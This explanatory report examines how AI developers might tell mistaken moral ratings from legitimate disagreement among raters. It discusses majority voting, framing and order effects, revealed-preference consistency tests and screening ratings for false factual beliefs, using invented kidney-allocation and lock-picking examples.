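# Telling rater error apart from legitimate moral disagreement

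## What a moral rating is, and the ways it could be mistaken

A moral rating is a person's recorded judgment that an act, an option or an AI system's response is right, wrong, better, worse or harmful. Companies that develop AI collect these judgments from paid workers and survey participants (raters) and use them to decide how their systems should behave. Raters often disagree. In some labelling work this causes little trouble because there is a ground truth, an independently known correct answer. For example, if someone labels a scan as healthy and a biopsy of the same patient finds a tumour, the label was wrong. No comparable test exists for whether a chatbot should help a user write a cruel joke. A rater who departs from the rest may have made a mistake or may see the matter differently. Philosophers, psychologists and computer scientists have proposed several ways of telling these cases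 apart, and some of them think developers should not correct moral ratings at all.

### How developers collect and use moral ratings

The simplest kind of rating is a choice between two options. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard method of training chatbots, a rater reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. A second program, the reward model, learns from many of these picks to predict which response people will prefer. The developer then adjusts the chatbot until the reward model scores its responses highly.

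In other tasks, raters choose a point on a scale. *Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) analysed two collections of ratings. In one of them, PluriHarms, raters score the harm in a prompt from 0 to 100. The three specialists who labelled data for *GuardTrace-VL* (2025), a project on detecting unsafe reasoning in AI models, chose from three values: 0 for safe, 0.5 for potentially harmful and 1 for harmful. A yes-or-no harm label is coarser still. For *ShieldCLIP* (2026), a safety method for models that handle both text and images, 20 annotators judged whether captions and pictures contained harmful or inappropriate content.

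Developers use the results in both training and testing. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the models Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 lists crowd workers' tasks as preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing, which means trying to provoke bad behaviour. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), drawing on a risk report that Anthropic published in August 2026, says that roughly 50,000 people had access to the company's human-feedback platforms and generated around 133 million exchanges between May 2025 and April 2026. That figure counts exchanges rather than ratings, and most of these people could hold open-ended conversations with the models, so the number of moral ratings must be much lower.

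OpenAI has also used ratings to revise its Model Spec, a public document setting out how its models should behave. In the survey for *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four possible responses to each of 5 to 20 prompts, which the company had picked because the ideal response might be a matter of opinion. Researchers looked for places where the rankings conflicted with the Spec and used them to propose amendments. Staff reviewed the proposals internally, adopted some, and postponed or set aside others.

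In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) had the same participants rate criteria for a good response from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this), where the size of the number showed how much the participant cared. The researchers used the resulting checklists to score five GPT-5 family models. They present the scores as a measure of agreement with the people they surveyed, and say that a higher score is not always better.

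### What a majority vote takes for granted

Most of these projects must combine several answers into one, usually by a vote. For *ShieldCLIP*, three annotators judged each item, and the majority's answer became the final human label. The researchers then measured how often their automatic labels agreed with it, so an automatic label that matched only the outvoted annotator counted as a disagreement. The procedure doesn't check whether that annotator had misread the caption or had a considered view of it.

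The rationale for voting goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet in the eighteenth century. Suppose each of three raters, independently of the others, gives the correct label with probability 0.8. The majority is correct if all three are (0.8³ = 0.512) or if exactly two are (3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.384), for a total of 0.896, which is better than one rater alone. If each is correct with probability 0.4, the total is 0.352, which is worse than one rater alone. Both results assume that there is a correct label. If there isn't, the probability of a rater being correct has no meaning, and the vote shows only which answer was more popular.

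One could instead defend voting as a fair way to make a necessary choice when people disagree. That is a decent argument for following the majority, but it gives no reason to think the minority was mistaken, just as losing an election doesn't show that the losing voters were wrong. It also fits poorly with the practice of storing the winning answer as a "gold" label, the standard against which researchers mark everything else.

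RLHF builds the premise in more deeply. Ghafouri and colleagues describe the usual practice, in which developers train reward models to predict the majority label and filter out or down-weight items on which raters disagree a lot. This practice rests on an unstated assumption that combining the answers recovers a true signal. More elaborate statistical models, which weight each rater by how well they agree with the others, rest on it too. Ghafouri and colleagues think the assumption is reasonable for tasks where one response is clearly of better quality, but less so for contested questions of value, where the answers may reflect different values, different readings of the question, or no settled opinion.

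*Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* (Khurana, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) separates annotators' errors, which come from misunderstanding or inattention, from cases in which several perspectives are valid. It notes that the computational linguist Barbara Plank calls the latter "human label variation" because "disagreement" could suggest that at least one party is wrong.

A gold label can depend on who supplied it. In *Paved with True Intents* (2026), people relabelled prompts from an existing safety dataset, and 27.5% of the prompts changed from harmful to safe or from safe to harmful. The prompts were unusually hard, drawn from cases that a strong safety filter had classified wrongly by the old labels, so the figure is weak evidence about ordinary prompts. But on each prompt that changed, the same rater's answer could be wrong by the old label and right by the new one.

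Minority views can also drop out without a vote. Hitzig and colleagues released their criteria in two versions, a full one that keeps conflicting views and a "core" one that keeps up to four highly rated, mutually compatible criteria per prompt. One prompt asks about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal. The full version contains both a request to leave out moral or religious commentary and a request to include the Islamic context, while the core version calls for a neutral tone and doesn't mention Islam. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that the core version often reflects the dominant perspectives among their participants. OpenAI likewise concentrated its Model Spec changes on preferences that the crowd shared, and left the disagreements for future research. Some developers take majority votes among AI models instead of people. For *Aegis2.0* (2025), a dataset for training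 safety filters, three models labelled each response safe or unsafe, and the majority label was used.

### One kidney, two patients

The rest of this report uses an invented case in which two patients need a kidney and only one kidney is available. Patient A is 35 and has been on the waiting list for one year. Patient B is 60 and has been on it for seven. Most raters favour A, who is younger, but one favours B, who has waited longer.

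In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) gave more than 400 people choices of this kind, describing each hypothetical patient by eight features. These included years on the waiting list but not age. The split of opinion between A and B is fictional.

Here are six stories about how the lone rating for B might have come about.

- The rater misread the screen. The patients had swapped sides since the previous question, and the rater meant to choose A. This is a slip, a rating that fails to express the rater's own view. Ghafouri and colleagues suspect something similar of an annotator who scored the same response, in which the AI merely repeated the user's words, at 47 on one occasion and at 1 on another.
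- The rater has no steady answer. Asked again next week, the same person picks A, and the week after that B, without being able to say what changed. Keswani and colleagues saw answers to repeated kidney questions change between 6 and 20% of the time on average.
- The rater believes that B would gain as many years of life from the transplant as A would. For these two patients, let us suppose, that is false.
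- The rater chose in ten seconds. After an unhurried hour with the arguments on both sides, and no new medical facts, the same person would take the answer back.
- B's description mentions a home town, which happens to be the rater's own. A flicker of warmth settled the matter, and the rater never noticed it.
- The rater believes that waiting creates a claim. B has stood in line for seven years, and to pass B over for someone who joined last year is unfair, even if the newcomer would live longer with the kidney. The rater knows the medical figures, has heard the case for the younger patient and gives the same answer every time.

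All six look the same in the dataset, where each appears as a single rating for B among ratings for A. A majority vote discards them all.

### Three senses of "mistaken"

Calling the rating for B mistaken could mean that it fails by the rater's own standards. The misread screen is the clearest case, since the rater wanted to choose A. The wavering rater is harder to classify. Two opposite answers to the same question cannot both express a fixed view, but the rater may think the two claims are evenly balanced, or may have changed their mind in between. The hasty verdict is also judged by the rater's own standards, which they have yet to apply, but one can doubt whether the judgment they would make after an hour's thought should override the one they did make. Most people would agree that home town should not decide who gets a kidney. A rater who agrees has fallen short of their own standard,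 but one who sincerely thinks people should look after others from their home town has not.

A rater can also be mistaken about the facts. The rater who overestimates how many years B would gain has a false belief about medicine, and a doctor with the right figures can correct it without taking a position on who deserves the kidney. The correction may or may not change the rating.

Someone might also object that the rater is wrong about morality itself, and that B does not have the stronger claim, whatever the rater thinks. This is the only objection that can apply to the rater in the last story, who is consistent and informed and would not change their mind after further thought. It would also be needed to show that the rater who openly favours people from home is mistaken. The same objection could equally apply to the majority.

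Whether that last charge makes sense depends on what moral judgments are, which philosophers dispute. Moral realists hold that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them, so a careful, well-informed rater can be wrong about the kidney, and so can everybody at once. Constructivists hold that moral truths are whatever a suitable procedure of practical reasoning would deliver, so a rating is mistaken if it departs from that result. Some constructivists start from each person's own values, which allows two raters to differ and both be right, while Kantian constructivists expect the same answer from every rational agent. Expressivists think a moral judgment expresses an attitude, such as approval or a plan, rather than describing a fact. They can still fault a rating for clashing with the rater's other attitudes or for resting on a false belief. The expressivist Simon Blackburn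 even makes sense of the thought "I might be wrong about this" as the worry that one's attitude would not survive an improvement in one's outlook. On all three accounts, the misread screen and the bad medical figures are still errors.

So the lack of an answer key does not show that no answer is wrong. A key records what people have already established. Before a post-mortem, nobody may know why a man died, but his death still had a cause. This comparison will not persuade an expressivist that a hidden moral fact decides between A and B, but it does show that "every answer is as good as every other" does not follow from "nobody can look it up". Anthropic's guidance for its models depends on distinguishing these two claims. *Claude's Constitution* says that "good values" does not mean a fixed set of "correct" values, but it also warns that training may leave a model with mistaken beliefs or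 flawed values. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* raises a different concern, that training models to choose which instructions to obey by the company's view of what is good for society would mean "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". However, a developer who collects moral ratings cannot avoid adjudicating entirely, because somebody has to decide what happens to the mark for B.

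There are five main views on when a moral rating may count as a mistake. The first is that a rating is mistaken when it contradicts the rater's other ratings. The second is that it is mistaken when it rests on a false factual belief. The third, based on reflective endorsement, is that it is mistaken if the rater would no longer accept it after thinking it over under good conditions. The fourth, which has roots in moral psychology, is that judgments from an unreliable mental process deserve less weight, whatever their content. The fifth rejects the other four and holds that developers should not correct people's moral ratings.

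## Contradicting oneself as the mark of error

If a person believes both that an act is wrong and that it isn't, one of the two beliefs is mistaken, and we can tell this without knowing whether the act is wrong. Demaree-Cotton (2014), in *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?*, points out that this is useful in ethics, where people agree on too few moral truths to check each other's judgments against them.

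Raters rarely contradict themselves so openly. More often they judge an act one way under one description and the opposite way under another. Demaree-Cotton argues that anyone who makes a moral judgment is committed to judging all relevantly similar cases alike. If it is wrong to divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five, it is still wrong when the narrator has a Scottish accent. An invariance test checks whether people keep to such commitments by changing only something morally irrelevant and seeing whether the rating stays the same. A framing effect is a change in judgment that comes from how a case is described or presented, not from what happens in it.

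Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, another philosopher, built an argument on framing effects. His target was moral intuitionism, the view that some moral judgments are justified without support from any other belief. Applied to a single rater, the central steps are these:

1. The rater judges an act right under one description and wrong under another.
2. The two descriptions differ in only one feature.
3. That feature makes no difference to whether the act is right. (This is the moral premise.)
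4. So the act is either right under both descriptions or wrong under both.
5. So at least one of the rater's two judgments is mistaken.

A developer can check premises 1 and 2 by reading the answers and the two texts, but accepting premise 3, that the changed feature is irrelevant, requires moral agreement. *The (un)reliability of moral judgments*, a survey of the experiments, makes the same point, but adds that some features seem irrelevant on a very wide range of moral theories. Hardly anyone thinks a patient's claim to a kidney depends on which side of the screen the patient appears on. People who disagree about which patient should get the kidney can therefore agree that a rater who always picks the patient on the left has made an error.

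Sinnott-Armstrong wanted a much broader conclusion. He argued that framing affects moral judgments in many circumstances and that we ought to know this, so in those circumstances we should not trust our moral intuitions without independent confirmation. Unlike the argument about one rater's two answers, this inference depends on how common and how strong framing effects are.

### Wording, order and disgust

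The best-known test of how wording affects choices is the disease problem, which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1981. They asked people to imagine a disease expected to kill 600 people. One group chose between Program A, under which 200 people will be saved, and Program B, which has a one-third chance of saving everybody and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. A second group chose between Program C, under which 400 people will die, and Program D, which has a one-third chance that nobody will die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 will. A and C have the same outcome, as do B and D, but 72% of the first group chose A and only 22% of the second chose C.

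Many researchers have since run similar experiments. McDonald, Graves and colleagues, including Sinnott-Armstrong, pooled 146 of them, with 49,564 participants, in *Valence framing effects on moral judgments* (2021). Each compared a positive wording, such as lives saved, with a negative wording of the same options, such as lives lost. For experiments that gave each wording to a different group, the average effect was d = 0.50, meaning that the groups differed by half a standard deviation. This is probably too high, because small studies with small effects were missing from the literature and a suspicious number of results were right at the threshold of statistical significance. Correcting for the missing studies lowered the estimate to 0.22. If ratings follow a bell curve, a random person from the group with the more favourable wording would then give a higher rating than a random person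 from the other group about 56% of the time, where 50% would mean no effect.

The evidence is also narrow, since 207 of the roughly 240 between-group effects in the analysis came from the disease problem or variants of it. In the original version, participants say which program they would favour, which is not quite the same as saying which is morally right. Demaree-Cotton left the problem out of her own review for that reason.

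The order in which people read cases also affects their moral judgments. In an experiment by Jonathan Haidt and Jonathan Baron that Demaree-Cotton describes, participants rated a car seller's lie about a likely defect when the buyer was a stranger, an acquaintance and a friend. Of those who read about the stranger first, 88% rated lying to the friend as worse than lying to the stranger, compared with 66% of those who read about the friend first. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) report that professional philosophers are no less prone to order effects.

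The form of the question can also reverse a ranking. In *Moral preference reversals*, participants who rated two acts separately thought it worse to kill one person directly and save many than to kill one person indirectly and save a few. When they saw the two acts together, the ranking reversed. This is awkward for AI developers, since some ask raters to score each response and others ask them to choose between two.

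Other supposed influences have not held up. *The (un)reliability of moral judgments* recounts a study in which researchers hypnotised people to feel disgust at a certain word and then had them read about Dan, a student representative who picks discussion topics that appeal to both professors and students. Some condemned him, and one explained that "it just seems like he's up to something". But *Does Incidental Disgust Amplify Moral Judgment?* (Landy and Goodwin, 2015) pooled 50 studies of disgust unrelated to the case being judged and found an effect of only d = 0.11, or −0.01 after correction for publication bias. Developers should therefore check that an irrelevant influence actually affects judgments before they discount ratings because of it.

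### Why group differences do not identify the person who erred

In most framing experiments, each participant sees only one version of the question. Nobody in the original disease experiment answered both versions, so nobody contradicted themselves. The 72% who favoured Program A included some who would have favoured it under either wording and some who would not, and their answers look identical.

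We can't tell from the two percentages how many people the wording would sway. Suppose everybody has a definite answer to each version. Some would choose the sure option when they read about lives saved and the gamble when they read about lives lost. Others might do the reverse. The gap between the groups, 72 − 22 = 50 points, is the share who switch in the usual direction minus the share who switch the other way. If nobody switches the other way, 50% of people change their answer. If 22% do, then 72% switch in the usual direction and 94% change their answer, which fits the data equally well.

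This underlies a dispute over how reliable moral judgments are. Demaree-Cotton treated the gap between two groups as the chance that a randomly chosen person would have answered differently under the other frame. In the car experiment the gap was 22 points, so she put the chance of an unchanged answer at 78%. The average chance across studies that found an effect was about 80%. Sinnott-Armstrong had said that a belief with a 45% chance of error is not justified. Demaree-Cotton thought 80% was probably high enough for a judgment to deserve some initial trust.

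McDonald and colleagues reply that Demaree-Cotton missed many published studies and that a gap between groups is not the chance that a frame decides a given person's answer. They are right on the second point. The gap gives the smallest share of people who could have switched, so at most 78% of people in the car experiment would have given the same answer under either frame, and the true share could be as low as 54%. However, they don't show that it is that low, and Demaree-Cotton has a good reason to expect framing to matter less in everyday cases, because most of these experiments use strange dilemmas on which few people have firm opinions.

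Kumar and May (2019), in *How to Debunk Moral Beliefs*, argue that sweeping arguments of this sort face a more general difficulty, because the suspect influence either is not a main basis of people's moral beliefs or does not make those beliefs unjustified. May also holds that framing changes only a minority of judgments, and those only slightly. McDonald, Yin and colleagues (2019), in *Do framing effects debunk moral beliefs?*, reply that even this would be enough to cause a problem. A developer with two conflicting answers from one rater need not settle this dispute, since one clear contradiction is an error however rare such contradictions are.

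To find these contradictions, a researcher has to give the same person both versions. Only 19 of the 109 articles in the 2021 meta-analysis did this. In *Moral framing effects within subjects*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2021) argue that comparisons between groups cannot show the true extent of framing effects. They tested the same people for four types of framing effect and concluded that the results strengthen the case against the reliability of some moral judgments.

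*Fallible but improvable* (2026) gives more detailed figures. In its main experiment, 1,313 participants judged five pairs of morally equivalent cases on a six-point scale. The two answers differed in 62% of the pairs, but this counts any difference, including a 4 for one case and a 5 for the other. The average gap was about one point per pair. Many of the participants whose answers differed had the same general view of both cases and expressed it a bit differently, which falls short of the flat contradiction that Sinnott-Armstrong's argument requires.

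### Consistency across trade-offs

A rater can also contradict themselves without seeing the same case twice. Suppose someone would give a kidney to Ann before Bob, to Bob before Carl, and to Carl before Ann. Each choice is fine by itself, but no ranking of the patients fits all three choices. The choices violate transitivity, the rule that if one option is at least as good as a second, and the second is at least as good as a third, then the first is at least as good as the third. Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) write in *Do large language models rank moral values?* that recent evidence suggests human moral judgments do follow this rule, allowing for some randomness in people's answers.

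Economists have a more demanding test, the Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference (GARP), for choices about how much of one good to give up for another. When a person chooses one option over another that was available, they reveal that they rank the chosen option at least as high. A chain of such choices can also rank options that never appeared together. Under GARP, a person who has revealed, directly or through a chain, that they rank option X at least as high as option Y must never choose Y when they could have had X with resources to spare.

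For example, suppose a surgical team has 12 days to divide between younger patients and patients who have waited a long time. In the first scenario, a transplant takes one day for a younger patient and two days for a long-waiting one. In the second, it takes two days for a younger patient and one for a long-waiting one. Three invented raters say which division is right:

| Rater | First scenario | Second scenario |
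|---|---|---|
| Mei | 8 younger, 2 long-waiting | 5 younger, 2 long-waiting |
| Omar | 2 younger, 5 long-waiting | 2 younger, 8 long-waiting |
| Ruth | 2 younger, 5 long-waiting | 5 younger, 2 long-waiting |

Every choice uses all 12 days. We assume only that helping more patients in one group is better if it takes nothing from the other. In the first scenario, Ruth could have helped 8 younger and 2 long-waiting patients, which is better than 5 and 2. She preferred 2 and 5, so she must rank 2 and 5 above 5 and 2. In the second scenario, she could have helped 2 younger and 8 long-waiting patients, which is better than 2 and 5. She preferred 5 and 2, so she must rank 5 and 2 above 2 and 5. These rankings contradict each other, so Ruth violates GARP.

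Mei and Omar disagree about who should come first, but both satisfy GARP. Mei's first choice would have taken 18 days in the second scenario, so she could not have repeated it, and the same goes for Omar's second choice in the first scenario. As *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) recounts, the economist Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that a finite set of choices satisfies GARP if and only if some well-behaved scoring of the options would make every choice the best one available. The theorem doesn't restrict whose interests the scoring favours, which makes GARP attractive for detecting error without punishing a minority view.

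In *A moral trade-off system produces intuitive judgments that are rational and coherent*, Guzmán, Barbato and colleagues (2022) gave a test of this kind to 1,745 American adults. The participants read about a war that one country is certain to win. That country can bomb the other side's civilians, which would end the war sooner and save soldiers in both armies, or fight on with conventional weapons, which would spare the civilians but lead to more deaths in total. In one version, 6 million soldiers will die if there is no bombing, and killing 4 million civilians would save almost all of them. The country can also choose something in between, saving about six soldiers for every four civilians killed. Participants said which outcome they felt was morally right.

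Each person judged 21 scenarios with different numbers under two sets of background facts. In the baseline, the civilians had opposed the war and the soldiers were conscripts. In the other set, either the civilians supported the war or the soldiers had volunteered. Guzmán and colleagues counted each person's GARP violations within each set, out of a possible 152. Between 71% and 78% of participants made none. Simulated raters who answered at random made a median of 61. Another group of simulated raters favoured saving soldiers more often when each civilian death saved more of them, just as people did on average, but their answers followed no consistent ranking. They made a median of 45.

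Some participants passed automatically, because anyone who always spares every civilian, or always saves as many soldiers as possible, satisfies GARP. But most participants chose a compromise at least once, and between 58% and 64% of those who did had no violations. Guzmán and colleagues take this as evidence against Joshua Greene's dual-process theory of moral judgment.

A violation may be only a slip. Guzmán and colleagues simulated slips by randomly changing one of the 21 answers from each participant with a perfect record. Only about 38% of the altered records still passed. The median number of violations was one or two, so a developer who rejected every rater with a violation would exclude many people who had misclicked once.

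People can do so well on this test and so badly on the disease problem because the tests vary different things. The war scenarios changed the numbers but kept the wording much the same, while the disease problem describes the same numbers in different words. A person can weigh lives consistently within each description and still weigh them differently when the description changes.

### Language models as raters

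Some developers use AI models in place of human raters, as in *Aegis2.0*. In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) found that such models are often inconsistent. They compared people's answers to moral dilemmas with those of GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5, all of which newer models have since replaced. People tend to prefer doing nothing to acting, which is called omission bias, and the models showed a stronger version of it.

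The models also had a bias towards answering "no". In an example from 404 Media, you are on an important call when your roommate has a serious problem. The models tended to answer "no" when asked whether you should leave the call to help, and also when asked whether you should stay on the call instead of helping, which is a contradiction. PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* reports that the human participants showed no such bias. If all the models on a panel lean towards "no", a majority vote among them will not remove the bias.

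Newer models have similar problems. Wasson and colleagues gave five models, including GPT-5.2, pairs of moral violations and asked which was worse. They tested each model at six levels of severity, which made 30 sets of answers, then repeated each set with the options in reverse order. The reversal changed the ranking or the pattern of inconsistencies in 26 of the 30 sets. The models ran with reasoning turned off and might do better with it on.

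When they also averaged each model's answers across severity levels and presentation orders, four of the five models appeared to have a clear moral ranking, with physical harm as the worst violation and disloyalty as the least bad. The averaging created this ranking, which matched none of the individual sets of answers. Developers who average ratings before checking them for consistency could make the same mistake with people as well as models.

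Descriptions of unrelated things can also sway a model's moral choices. In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) put short descriptions of things like picnics and foul smells before moral questions. In one small model, unpleasant descriptions cut the probability of choosing the moral action by more than 30% on average, even in clear-cut cases. Pleasant and neutral descriptions lowered it too, so unpleasantness can explain only part of the drop.

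### Objections

A consistent prejudice passes these tests. A rater who always gives the kidney to the patient from their own home town makes choices that are transitive and satisfy GARP, and so does a rater who always spares the civilians. Wasson and colleagues accept that an AI model's choices may fit a ranking even if the process behind them has nothing to do with morality.

An invariance test would reveal a contradiction in the prejudiced rater's judgments only if the rater agrees that home town is irrelevant. If the tester swaps the two patients' home towns and changes nothing else, the rater will switch sides. But a rater who openly favours people from home rejects premise 3, so the switch contradicts nothing they believe. A tester should therefore ask raters whether the changed feature ought to matter before counting a switch as an error.

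Guzmán and colleagues' experiment raises the same issue. Participants' answers implied a weight on civilian lives of 0.80 when the soldiers were volunteers and 0.61 when they were conscripts, on a scale where 0.5 means equal concern for civilians and soldiers. Guzmán and colleagues treat this difference as a sensible response to the soldiers' consent, but someone who thinks a volunteer's life counts as much as a conscript's would see it as a bias.

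Wordings that look equivalent may give people different information. "200 people will be saved" leaves open what happens to the other 400, so a reader might suppose that some of them will survive, whereas "400 people will die" rules this out. Żuradzki argues in *Rational framing effects and morally valid reasons* that people who reverse their choice in the disease problem may be responding to reasons, including moral ones. McDonald and colleagues answer that critics would have to show this case by case, and that frames which really are equivalent still reveal unreliability. This is a fair defence of their general argument, but whoever designs each test still has to show that its two versions are equivalent.

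The disease problem has another weakness as a test of individuals. The sure program saves 200 people, and the gamble saves 200 on average. Someone who cares only about the expected number of survivors would rate the two programs equally and could reasonably let the wording decide between them. A forced choice makes this person seem to have changed their mind about which program is better. An "equally good" option would remove much of the problem.

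Experts sometimes disagree about which cases are equivalent. In one experiment in Demaree-Cotton's review, participants considered whether a person is obliged to shoot someone to save others. Among non-philosophers, 53% said yes when the person was called Jim, but only 19% did when the person was "you". Sinnott-Armstrong counts the identity of the agent as irrelevant. Demaree-Cotton disagrees, because readers know a great deal about their own motives, feelings and abilities and almost nothing about Jim's. More ratings will not settle this dispute, because it is about premise 3.

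Order effects can be equally hard to interpret. *Framing Effects*, a set of lecture notes on moral psychology, cites evidence that one scenario can draw attention to part of the causal structure of the next. The order has no bearing on whether the act is right, but it may lead the reader to notice something that does, and the answer given second could then be the better one.

Even if the rater accepts premise 3 and the two answers do conflict, the developer still does not know which to keep. McDonald and colleagues write that one judgment must be incorrect "even if we do not know which one". In the transplant example, Ruth gave the same answer as Omar in the first scenario and the same answer as Mei in the second. Changing either answer could make her consistent, but she would end up with Mei's priorities if she changed the first and Omar's if she changed the second. Discarding both answers,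 or removing Ruth from the dataset, avoids the choice but also loses whatever view she has.

The obvious remedy is to ask Ruth. When the participants in *Fallible but improvable* got a second chance to judge the pairs, they fully resolved 46% of their inconsistencies and left 30% unchanged. They did better when they saw the two cases side by side. Some kept their answers even after recognising that the answers were inconsistent. Asking may not always work. Kahneman thought that in some cases there is no underlying preference for the frame to distort, and that people's moral intuitions are about descriptions rather than about what happens. If Ruth is like this, at least one of her answers is wrong by her own standards, but she has no settled view from which the developer could work out which.

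## False factual beliefs as the mark of error

A rater can pass every test of consistency and still have the facts wrong, like the one who chose Patient B in the false belief that B would gain as many years of life as Patient A. Suppose this rater gives the kidney to whoever would gain more years from it, or to whoever has waited longer if the gains are equal. The rater chooses B, who has waited longer, only because of the false belief. If a doctor supplies the true figures, the rater will choose A by the same rule.

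This is the main appeal of treating a moral rating as mistaken when it rests on a false factual belief. The rater's own values favor giving the kidney to A, so a developer who keeps the rating for B out of respect for those values misreads them. Some raters already treat their judgments as open to correction in this way. In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 people about who should receive a kidney. Six of them lacked confidence in their judgments and noted that more information about the patients might change their decision.

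A false belief spoils the rating only if correcting the belief, without changing the rater's values, would change the rating. If the rater had overestimated B's gain by only a year or two, A would still have come out ahead and the rating would have been the same.

### Screening ratings for factual error

Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg (2021), in *How AI Can Aid Bioethics*, propose correcting people's moral judgments for ignorance, confusion and partiality, and use kidney transplants as their test case. They take the idea from Thurgood Marshall, a US Supreme Court justice, who argued in 1972 that Americans knew little about the death penalty and would find it unacceptable if they knew more. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg want an AI system to predict what people would say about a case if they were informed, rational and impartial. They point out that most people already criticise others for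 judging in ignorance, so to call ignorance an error "is not to impose external standards that they reject".

To measure ignorance, they suggest testing what participants know or giving them different amounts of information. If a judgment changes, and the participant agrees that the new information is relevant, everyone should accept that the informed judgment is better, or at least closer to the participant's real values. A developer could turn this into a screen for ratings:

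1. Ask the rater which facts the rating depends on and what the rater believes about each.
2. Show the rater the best evidence on those facts, including how uncertain it is. Show a randomly chosen comparison group something unrelated.
3. Ask for the beliefs and the rating again, and ask whether the evidence was relevant.
4. Compare the answers. If the belief and the rating both changed, and the rater thinks the evidence was relevant, the first rating probably rested on a factual error. If the belief changed and the rating did not, the rating did not depend on that belief alone. If the belief stayed the same, the screen has not yet tested the rating.

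The comparison group is needed because people also revise moral judgments for other reasons. In *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* (2026), 2,159 participants each judged two dilemmas, saw a short display or did an unrelated task, and then judged the dilemmas again. Participants changed their verdict or lost confidence in it for 5.3% of judgments after the unrelated task, and for 15.9% after a display about how controversial the dilemma was. So if 20 of 100 raters change their verdict or lose confidence in it after seeing medical evidence, about five might have done so anyway, and more if the evidence also reveals that people disagree.

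False information can also change people's moral choices. In *Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Chan, Doyle and colleagues gave participants a random assessment of their moral outlook before they chose between pairs of kidney patients. Participants who were told by a supposed AI that they would care more about life expectancy then favoured patients with a higher life expectancy. A changed rating is therefore evidence of an earlier mistake only if the information that changed it was true.

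An invented case shows what the screen can separate. A user asks a chatbot how to pick a common door lock, and four raters must say whether answering is acceptable. Each rater multiplies the probability that an answer leads to a burglary by the loss from a burglary, which all four put at $2,000. Each then compares the result with the largest expected loss they would tolerate.

| Rater | Chance of a burglary per answer | Expected loss | Tolerable loss | Rating |
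|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nadia | 1 in 1,000 | $2 | $5 | Acceptable |
| Paul | 1 in 100 | $20 | $5 | Unacceptable |
| Irene | 1 in 500 | $4 | $5 | Acceptable |
| Tomas | 1 in 500 | $4 | $1 | Unacceptable |

Nadia and Paul both tolerate an expected loss of up to $5 and differ only about the probability of a burglary. Suppose good evidence puts it at 1 in 500, which makes the expected loss $4. Paul then changes his rating. Nadia's estimate was also wrong, since she thought burglaries half as likely as they are, but she keeps her rating. A rating changes only when the estimate crosses 5 ÷ 2,000, or 1 in 400, and her estimate was below that both before and after the correction.

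Irene and Tomas already agree with the evidence. They disagree because Irene accepts a risk five times as large, and statistics about burglary won't change that. Yet Tomas's rating is identical to Paul's in the dataset. The developer should still ask Tomas why he draws the line at $1, because a threshold can depend on factual beliefs. If he thinks that hardly anyone asks about locks for a good reason, he might raise it after seeing figures on how many people lock themselves out.

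Confusion and partiality are harder to correct without taking sides. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg would look for confusion by varying how much participants have to consider. If someone gives a feature great weight when each patient has nine features but not when each has three, the extra detail may have confused them. It may also have given them a reason to weigh that feature differently, and Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg admit that these two explanations are hard to tell apart.

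They would address partiality by leaving out features that people say should not count, and by checking for proxies such as postal codes, which correlate with race and wealth. The vast majority of their survey participants rejected race, gender, religion and wealth as grounds for allocating kidneys. But removing a feature overrides any rater who thinks it should count, like the one who openly favours people from home. There may be excellent reasons to override such raters, but they are moral reasons, and the argument from false beliefs was appealing because it did not depend on moral reasons.

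### Disagreement that survives shared facts

If most moral disagreements were like Nadia and Paul's, factual screening would settle most of them. The philosopher Richard Boyd, a moral realist, thought that agreement on nonmoral questions would eliminate almost all disagreement about ordinary moral issues. The philosopher Richard Brandt looked for a moral disagreement that would remain even when people agreed on the facts. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Psychology*, he studied the Hopi people of the American Southwest and reported in 1954 that Hopi children tied captured birds to strings and played with them so roughly that the birds seldom lived long. One informant told him that nobody objected.

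Brandt looked for a factual belief that would explain this, such as that birds feel no pain or that animals are rewarded in the afterlife for their suffering. His Hopi informants believed neither, and he concluded that they and white Americans had a "basic difference of attitude". His approach is close to the first step of the screen, although he only asked about beliefs and did not try to change them.

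Michele Moody-Adams objects that practices and utterances take their meaning from their culture, so an outsider can't be certain that the two sides are judging the same thing. The encyclopedia replies that careful observation and interviews can justify some confidence. Developers face a small version of her problem whenever raters in several countries read the same prompt, and they too would learn more from asking raters how they understood the prompt than from the scores.

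John Doris and Alexandra Plakias later made a similar case with experiments. *Moral Realism, Moral Disagreement, and Moral Psychology* (Fitzpatrick 2014) describes one in which American and Chinese students read about a murder in a town with a history of ethnic violence. In the story, the authorities frame an innocent man because a riot will kill many people unless they punish someone at once. The American students tended to say this was wrong, while the Chinese students tended to say it was right and that the townspeople were responsible for the man's punishment. The researchers also asked factual questions, such as whether the man would suffer and whether riots would cause suffering, and found no significant difference between the groups.

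Doris and Plakias infer that differing views of the nonmoral facts don't readily explain the disagreement. The inference is plausible, but agreement on the questions the researchers asked doesn't rule out disagreement on others, such as whether the public would eventually discover the deception. Fitzpatrick adds that both groups seem to value individual liberty and social harmony but differ over how to trade one against the other. He also thinks further reflection might bring them closer. For a developer, a disagreement about that trade-off is still a difference in values, like the one between Irene and Tomas.

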